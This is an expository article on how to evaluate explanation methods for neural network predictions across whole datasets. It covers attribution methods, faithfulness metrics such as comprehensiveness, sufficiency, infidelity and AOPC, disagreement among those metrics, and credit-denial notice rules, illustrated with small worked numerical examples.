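# Scoring Explanations of Neural Network Predictions Across Whole Datasets

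## Explanations of predictions and why single examples are not enough

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or news articles, into a fixed set of classes. It does this through layers of arithmetic with up to millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why it classified one photograph as "horse" and the next as "cow". Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain such predictions. Most XAI methods take a trained model and a single prediction and return an explanation of that prediction, often a copy of the image with the important pixels coloured in. Dozens of these methods exist, but there is much less agreement on how to tell good ones from bad ones. For years, a common way to judge a method was to inspect a few printed examples of its explanations.

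### From a class score to an explanation

The network computes a raw number for every class, called the class score (or logit). A last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. If a photograph gets scores of 6 for "horse", 3 for "cow" and 1 for "dog", the softmax gives "horse" a probability of about 95%, and "horse" is the prediction. An explanation of this prediction says what in the photograph produced the score of 6, or the probability of 95%. Explaining the score is slightly different from explaining the probability, because the probability of "horse" also rises when the score for "cow" falls.

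*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates explanations of predictions with a model that diagnoses flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. This is a feature attribution, which gives one number to each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. For images, people also call it a saliency map or heatmap. A rationale is a cruder explanation that selects part of the input, such as five words of a film review, as the reason for the prediction.

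The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score would move if that feature changed slightly. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this goes wrong in a network with a single input *x*. Its output equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, and only *x* can have raised it. But at *x* = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and *x* gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradients of the model's output $F$ on the way:

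$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its integral is ½. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and passes the prediction score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it has divided the whole score among the input features. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops earlier, at the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse maps that respond to different visual patterns. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result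 is a blurry heatmap, 14 × 14 cells in some standard networks, of the regions that count in favour of the class.

LIME and SHAP do not need access to the model's internals. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random sets of words or image patches, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP reveals the features one by one and measures how much the expected output changes at each step. Because each change depends on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages over every possible order. This average is impractical to compute exactly for more than a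 few features, so practitioners use estimates such as KernelSHAP.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture. A heatmap that lights up the horse will please any viewer, and it is wrong about the model. A heatmap that lights up the watermark looks broken and is right. The first is plausible, meaning that it convinces people. The second is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. (Some papers write "fidelity" or "correctness" for faithfulness.)

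A single heatmap cannot show whether the model and the explanation method are working, however closely it is inspected. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evaluation literature, considers the possibilities for an image of a bird. If the heatmap covers the bird, either the model and the explanation method both work, or the model is flawed and the method has missed the flaw. If the heatmap falls elsewhere, either the model is flawed and the method has caught the flaw, or the model is fine and the method has failed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites a related warning from Adebayo and colleagues, who found that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes in an image without using any model. The outline of a horse produced by such a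 filter can look like an explanation of the prediction "horse".

Evidence from outside an explanation can help show whether to believe it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This odd explanation is easy to believe because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Without that evidence, the weights could have been an error by LIME.

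### What a handful of heatmaps leaves open

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five ran a study with users. Anecdotal evidence is weak because the people who propose a method also choose which examples to show. Even a mediocre method will produce a few excellent-looking heatmaps out of a thousand, and researchers who show only those can mislead readers without intending to.

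The quality of an explanation also varies from input to input, even for a fixed model and method. In the toy network above, gradient times input gives *x* = 0.5 an attribution of 0.5, which is correct, and *x* = 2 an attribution of 0, which is wrong. The choice of example therefore determines whether the method looks accurate. LIME has a similar weakness. Its inventors acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

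Then there is what Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, call the disagreement problem: different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on a prediction and 21 had often run into conflicts. Hardly any of them compared the raw numbers, since 24 thought the scales of different methods incomparable. They compared which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign. The researchers turned these habits into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

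$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign or both also match.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants described by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,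 which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters. It may, but the two figures also come from different methods, so comparing them cannot show whether unit size caused the difference.

The researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and students. Participants mostly preferred one because of the method's reputation or because it matched their own intuition, which is again a judgment of plausibility. Fourteen of them had encountered such conflicts at work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's figure that 86% of responses showed arbitrary heuristics or no answer is based on only these fourteen people.

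Explanation methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Even though everything about this model is known, Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that each method builds in its own assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent, and that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense until those assumptions are stated.

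Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on COMPAS, but this is expected because both are built on the same derivative, and they could fail in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train the model. That may spare practitioners some confusion, but it doesn't establish whether the explanations are faithful.

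### One score per prediction, then a summary

The alternative to picking examples is to fix a rule in advance and apply it to every prediction in a test set. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write this as a chain. In slightly simplified notation:

$$f(x) = \hat{y}, \qquad \Phi(x, f, \hat{y}; \lambda) = \hat{e}, \qquad \Psi(\Phi, x, f, \hat{y}; \tau) = \hat{q}$$

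The model $f$ turns an input into a prediction $\hat{y}$, the explanation method $\Phi$ turns the prediction into an explanation $\hat{e}$, and the metric $\Psi$ turns the explanation into one number, $\hat{q}$. λ and τ are settings that somebody has to choose, such as the baseline of Integrated Gradients or the grey value with which a metric paints over pixels. A final step summarises the scores over the dataset, most simply by their mean, as in the worked example for Quantus, an open-source toolkit of such metrics. With two methods and a thousand images, an evaluator gets a thousand pairs of scores and can count how often each method scores better.

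A low score can come from a fault in any part of the evaluation. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the data. The metric itself may also be unreliable, and Hedström and colleagues built the MetaQuantus framework to study that problem.

Explanations are hard to score because there is normally no ground truth to compare them with. To measure a classifier's accuracy, people label the test images and count how many predictions match. Labeling an explanation would require knowing what the model used, and no annotator knows that, because the network learned its parameters in training. A person can draw a box around the horse, but the box shows what a person would use, which may not be what the model used. Even when researchers plant the relevant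 feature in artificial data, the model may have learned to rely on something else. Most metrics therefore test for some property that a good explanation ought to have.

### Families of metrics, and the part people play

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, sort the metrics into six families:

- Faithfulness: do the features with high attributions affect the model's output more than the others?
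- Robustness: does the explanation stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly and the output hardly moves?
- Localisation: does the attribution fall on a region marked in advance, such as a box around the object?
- Randomisation: does the explanation change when someone scrambles the model's parameters or explains a different class?
- Complexity: does the explanation rest on few features?
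- Axiomatic: does the explanation satisfy a formal rule, for instance that attributions sum to the change in output?

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explainability in models that combine several kinds of data, still uses this grouping, but there are others. Nauta and colleagues distinguish 12 properties of a good explanation, and Dembinsky and colleagues sort metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The families also don't carry equal weight as evidence about the model. For example, a method that ignored the network and always highlighted the same single pixel would score very well on robustness and complexity.

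None of the six requires a person to judge each explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls such evaluation functionally-grounded and distinguishes it from two kinds that involve people. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard automatic scores as stand-ins, most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of model or explanation is understandable. Others, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, object that user studies favour simple explanations that match expectations and penalise those closer to the network's behaviour. Both views have merit because usefulness and faithfulness are different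 qualities. Showing that an explanation is useful to people requires testing it with people, but those who cannot see inside the model are badly placed to judge whether the explanation is faithful to it.

Evaluation is semi-automatic when a computer does the scoring and grouping, while people choose the criterion and its settings and interpret the results. For example, a faithful heatmap of the horse classifier puts all its weight on the watermark, so a localisation metric that compares it with a box drawn around the horse will give it a score of zero. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that localisation fails when the model does not consider the object, whatever the quality of the explanation. Someone has to look at the image to see that the fault lies with the model.

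## Deciding what an explanation claims before scoring it

A heatmap that highlights the watermark in a horse photograph may mean that the model would lose confidence in "horse" without the watermark, that the watermark alone would be enough for "horse", or that removing the watermark would lower the class score by a particular amount. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort metrics into three similar groups. Dependence metrics test whether disturbing the named features moves the score, retained support metrics test whether those features are enough to support the score, and correspondence metrics test whether the attributions predict changes in the score. An evaluator therefore has to decide which claim an explanation makes before choosing a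 metric.

The general definition of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation claims. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found no consistent formal definition in research on language models and traced the existing tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so their explanations should match. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations for those inputs should match too. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps depend on the third assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. They treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter, and an evaluator can test those claims by erasing the parts.

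Jacovi and Goldberg don't accept human judgment or better decisions by users as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights show whether the model is right, but they would learn nothing about how it decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input.

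A small model shows how much depends on the choice of claim. Suppose a classifier looks for three words in a film review, and its probability of "positive" is

$$s(x) = 0.8\,\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$$

where each $x_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. The first two words, say "superb" and "brilliant", are interchangeable: either one adds 0.8, and the second adds nothing more. The third, "pleasant", adds 0.1. The review to explain contains all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 0.9. Removing a word sets its feature to 0.

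### Whether the named features are needed, and whether they are enough

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two now-standard measures for rationales. Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input with the rationale $R$ removed, and $x_R$ is the input with only $R$ kept. The score $s$ is the probability the model assigns to the class it originally predicted.

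$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the rationale is gone, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is left. Despite its name it measures a loss, so lower is better. For the film review, four possible rationales give these values:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
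|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| {x3} | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| {x1, x3} | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The word "superb" (x1) alone preserves almost the whole score, so {x1} does well on sufficiency. But removing it changes nothing, because "brilliant" (x2) keeps the score the same, so {x1} gets the lowest possible comprehensiveness here. The weak word "pleasant" (x3) has no substitute, so {x3} scores higher on comprehensiveness, and the two criteria rank {x1} and {x3} in opposite orders. The criteria also disagree on the best pair of words, since {x1, x2} scores highest on comprehensiveness and {x1, x3} on sufficiency.

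The criteria conflict here because the first two words interact. Keeping only $R$ is the same as removing everything else, so a rationale's sufficiency loss equals the comprehensiveness of the words it leaves out. If the score were a plain sum, such as 0.4x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.1x3, the sufficiency loss and comprehensiveness of any rationale would add up to 0.9. Higher comprehensiveness would then mean an equally lower sufficiency loss, and both criteria would rank rationales the same way. So the criteria can conflict only when features do not contribute independently, and Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse the assumption of independence.

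The results of DeYoung and colleagues show the same kind of reversal. They turned each attribution into a rationale by keeping its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of words, and averaged the scores over these cut-offs. They compared gradients with attention weights, which a network computes internally to set how much each word counts. On five of the seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. The gaps are often small. On film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 against 0.129 for attention on comprehensiveness, and 0.112 against 0.097 on sufficiency, where lower is better. Reversals don't always occur, since LIME beat both methods on both measures for the same reviews. But a researcher choosing between gradients and attention on these datasets could have justified either choice by reporting only one measure.

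The names of the criteria can also be misleading, because researchers use the same names for different computations. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) bases "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" on whether the predicted label changes, ignoring how much the probability changes. If the film classifier answers "positive" above 0.5, removing either {x1} or {x3} doesn't change the label, so both get a comprehensiveness of 0 even though removing them changes the probability by different amounts. In this version a high sufficiency is good, the reverse of the convention in ERASER.

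### Whether the attributions predict changes in the score

Because an attribution contains numbers, an evaluator can ask more of it than of a rationale. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, require the attributions of a group of features to rise and fall with the effect of removing that group. Their measure, now usually called faithfulness correlation, fixes a group size $n$, draws many groups $S$ of that size, and correlates two quantities across the draws:

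$$\mathrm{FC}(\phi) = \underset{|S|=n}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. The evaluator chooses the group size and the value that replaces a removed feature. Bhatt and colleagues add that the estimate may be inaccurate, because a large input has too many groups to try them all.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already proposed a measure that replaces the correlation with a squared error and allows any kind of change to the input. They draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the change in the score with the change that the attribution predicts:

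$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. The product $\phi^{\top} I$ multiplies each attribution by the amount its feature changed, so infidelity treats attributions as rates per unit of change. An evaluator must rescale attributions from methods that report whole contributions, such as gradient times input, before comparing them. In the film example, every removed feature changes from 1 to 0, so the two conventions give the same values.

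Infidelity is the stricter measure. Doubling every attribution doubles the predicted changes, which alters the infidelity but not the correlation.

Shapley values and occlusion give different attributions for the film review. The Shapley values are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which split the 0.8 equally between the two interchangeable words. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when each word is removed alone, and gives (0, 0, 0.1).

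| Words removed | Actual drop in score | Drop predicted by (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | Drop predicted by (0, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the evaluator removes words one at a time, the second attribution is perfect, with an infidelity of 0, and the first has an infidelity of (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.107. If the evaluator removes x1 and x2 together, the first is perfect and the second has an infidelity of 0.64. If the evaluator weights all six rows equally, the two attributions tie. Adding a seventh comparison that removes all three words gives the first attribution the lower infidelity.

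Faithfulness correlation flips even more sharply. For groups of one word, the Shapley attribution has a correlation of −1 and the occlusion attribution has +1, and the signs are reversed for groups of two. Here the group size, which looks like a technical setting, determines which explanation gets the best possible score and which gets the worst.

Yeh and colleagues proved general results that explain the pattern. The attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient when the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature. Occlusion is optimal when the perturbation removes one feature completely, and the Shapley value is optimal when it removes groups of features, weighted by size in a particular way. The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. But it also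 makes low infidelity weak evidence for a method built around the same perturbations, unless those perturbations suit the question being asked.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write all such criteria in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional, to show where they differ. For an explanation $e$ of the output at $x$,

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\big[\,\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\,\big]$$

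The comparison distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The assessment rule ℓ turns the model's scores on the original and an altered input into a judgment, usually one number. The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines all the judgments, usually by taking their mean. Together, these three choices form the specification Σ.

| Criterion | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
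|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random perturbations of the input | squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | groups of fixed size replaced | the actual drop paired with the sum of attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | drop in the score | mean of one comparison |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | drop in the score, with a minus sign | mean of one comparison |

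The minus signs make a higher result mean greater faithfulness in every row.

The paper places four more metrics in the same scheme. Two remove or restore features in order of importance and measure how the score changes. The other two add noise to the top-ranked features, which should change the score a lot, or to the remaining features, which should change it little.

Rules keep the scheme from merely relabelling metrics. The choice of comparison inputs cannot depend on the model, the assessment may use only the model's scores at the two inputs, and raising any single assessment cannot lower the total. A translation must also rank every pair of explanations as the original metric does. The division into parts is still not unique, since a step of the calculation could move from assessment to aggregation. The division is useful mainly for locating a disagreement. In the film example, the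 two infidelity results share an assessment and an aggregation rule and differ only in their comparisons, so a disagreement about them should be about which removals matter.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They construct a model score over four on/off features, and three attributions for it, so that each criterion ranks a different attribution first. The score never falls when a feature is switched on, so the reversal doesn't require an unusual model. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

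The scheme covers attributions and rationales for single predictions of a fixed model. It excludes evaluations that alter the model, for example by retraining it after removing features. The paper also leaves out written explanations from language models and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. Stability tests do not fit either, because they recompute the explanation for a slightly different input, while the functional assigns a score to one fixed explanation.

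### Incomplete requirement, competing concepts or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues use these translations to argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of words or numbers doesn't make one. A user could take a rationale to mean that the prediction depends on the listed words, or that those words would be enough to produce it. On this view, the criteria all require accuracy but test different claims, and an evaluator should ask which claim fits the explanation's use.

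On a rival reading, people hold competing concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, and so disagree about which facts matter at all. For example, one person might require the model's internal computation to run through the highlighted features, while another might be satisfied if removing those features lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share one standard, since each judges an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs. This reply is weakened by the fact that their scheme admits only criteria of that kind, so the agreement follows partly from the selection. A test of internal computation would not be among the eight. However, the paper limits its conclusion to the metrics within its scope.

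The other rival account is measurement error, in which every metric measures the same quantity, some less accurately than others. Much research on testing metrics takes this view. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes how Chan and colleagues, lacking ground truth, measured how well each metric separates random explanations from non-random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better than the other metrics. But two metrics can both pass this test and still rank two non-random explanations in opposite orders. In the film example, the criteria disagree even though there is no noise, no sampling and no altered input on which the model's behaviour is in doubt.

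Error can still add to the disagreement in real evaluations. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large comparison of methods and metrics, found that faithfulness metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly, while metrics designed to fix particular weaknesses in the others give notably different rankings. If fixing a weakness changes the ranking, that weakness may have partly caused the original ranking. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices could be either part of an explanation's claim or a source of error. The replacement value, for example, is part of the claim if the user wants a comparison with a particular alternative, but a source of error if the user only wants the feature removed.

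Jacovi and Goldberg called faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The paper discusses models in which a selector picks words from the text and a predictor sees only those words. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the selected words, or rationale, as faithful by construction and did not report faithfulness scores for these models. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of words, for instance by selecting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other. The predictor would receive exactly that rationale, but a reader would learn nothing useful from it.

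To test whether the positions of highlighted words could reveal a model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the decision from those positions alone. For one two-stage model on IMDB film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the model's predictor used the positions, only that nothing guaranteed otherwise. They therefore require the model's actual process to match the behaviour that people infer from the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues agree that faithfulness depends on how people read an explanation, but they also ask for a reason why a particular reading is the right one for its setting.

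### What the rules on credit denials settle

The legal purpose of US credit denial notices can supply such reasons. When a lender turns down an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), on decisions by complex algorithms, also quotes the rule that failing to reach the lender's qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues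 note that this did not affect the statute or the official interpretation.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find the reasons for declining an applicant. Their model predicts the probability that the applicant will default, which they convert to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. They choose a reference profile that the bank would approve and take the difference between its log-odds and the applicant's. They divide this difference among the factors using Shapley values, which they compute by switching factors from the reference values to the applicant's. They call this single-baseline version B-Shap. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. They recommend treating closely related factors as one,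 partly because switching them separately can create combinations unlike any in the data.

The demonstration uses simulated data on 50,000 customers, and applicants are declined if their predicted default probability is above 25%. For one applicant declined at 29.4%, the age of the credit history accounted for 59% of the difference from the reference after grouping, and the number of recent credit inquiries accounted for 36%, so those two would go into the notice.

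Shanklin and colleagues show that picking the largest B-Shap shares ranks notices of a given length exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. The variant replaces groups of factors with their reference values and weights each group using the Shapley value. It then correlates the drop in the risk score with the fraction of the notice's named factors that were replaced. This equivalence lets them treat a procedure for writing notices as an evaluation and check its choices against the law. They check the reference profile and the treatment of interactions, and leave the assessment and aggregation rules for later work.

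A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference near the approval threshold. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the threshold but don't require it.

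Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their demonstration uses a profile made from the 75th percentile of each predictor, which has a default probability of 1.6%. The declined applicant is 3.24 above this reference in log-odds but only 0.22 above the cut-off. More than nine tenths of the difference that B-Shap divides up therefore lies between the reference and the cut-off, where the bank would have approved the loan.

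B-Shap's shares always add up to the full difference, so an exact sum cannot be used to choose the reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum only shows that the method accounted for the comparison it was given. The sum also cannot show which entry in a grouped factor to name. For example, a large share for revolving credit could come from high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

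The law doesn't specify how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap assigns 2 each to short history and high utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either short history or high utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

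Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case. Suppose the film formula were a risk score in which x1 and x2 are bad entries and either one triggers the full penalty of 0.8. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so this rule would rank the minor entry x3 first. B-Shap gives 0.4 each to x1 and x2 and ranks them at the top, although the applicant would have to correct both to benefit. The official interpretation requires the notice to contain the principal reasons but has no rule for dividing a joint effect, so a lender still has to justify whichever ranking it uses.

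## Removing features and measuring the change in the prediction

Someone who evaluates image heatmaps usually has no statute to say which comparison matters. The common practice is to take the explanation's ranking at face value, remove the features in that order and record how the prediction changes:

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Remove the top feature by putting a replacement value in its place, such as grey for a pixel, and record the model's output for the class it originally predicted.
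3. Remove the next feature as well, without restoring the first, record the output again, and continue for a fixed number of steps.
4. Turn the recorded outputs into one number, and average that number over all the inputs in the dataset.

Because the removals accumulate, the procedure can detect features that stand in for each other, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the film review. A test that removes each word separately would miss them. However, the procedure uses only the order of the attributions, so it can't distinguish a method that gets their sizes right from one that gets only the order right.

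### Pixel flipping and the area over the curve

Bach and colleagues used this procedure on images of handwritten digits in their 2015 paper introducing layer-wise relevance propagation, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Each pixel had only two possible values, so they removed a pixel by flipping it to the other value, which is why the procedure is called pixel flipping. They also tested negative attributions by computing the attributions for the class "8" on images of a 3 and flipping the pixels that counted most against an 8. At some intermediate numbers of flips, the classifier labelled the 3 as an 8. This is good evidence that the negative attributions marked the pixels that distinguished the two digits.

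A coloured pixel has no opposite value to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore divided photographs into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and overwrote each region with random colours. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big] \Big\rangle$$

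Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals, and $f$ is the output for the predicted class. The angle brackets denote an average over the dataset. A good ranking makes the output fall early, which gives a large AOPC.

Suppose an evaluator removes three regions from one photograph, first in the heatmap's order and then in a random order:

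| Regions removed | Output, heatmap's order | Drop | Output, random order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AOPC | | 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 | | 0.65 / 4 = 0.1625 |

The heatmap's AOPC of 0.375 means little without the random order's 0.1625 for comparison. Some models lose confidence after any damage to the image, so every removal order gets a high AOPC. If the random order had scored 0.36, the heatmap would have been barely better than random. A single random order can also score unusually high or low by chance, so Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, scored 100 random orders for each image and used their mean as the baseline.

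Samek and colleagues' experiment shows why the baseline matters. They took 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. They removed the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the random colours. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, ahead of deconvolution (an older method that also works backwards through the network) and plain gradients. On SUN397, gradients did worse than a random order. They used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both sets of scenes, and on MIT Places images gradients did better than random at first. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images differ from the training images, and that gradients are unreliable where the model has had no training.

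All five researchers had also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation. They argue that the test does not favour their method, because it uses only the order of the regions and not the rule that relevance must add up to the prediction score. That is a fair point about the design, but they compared their method with only two others.

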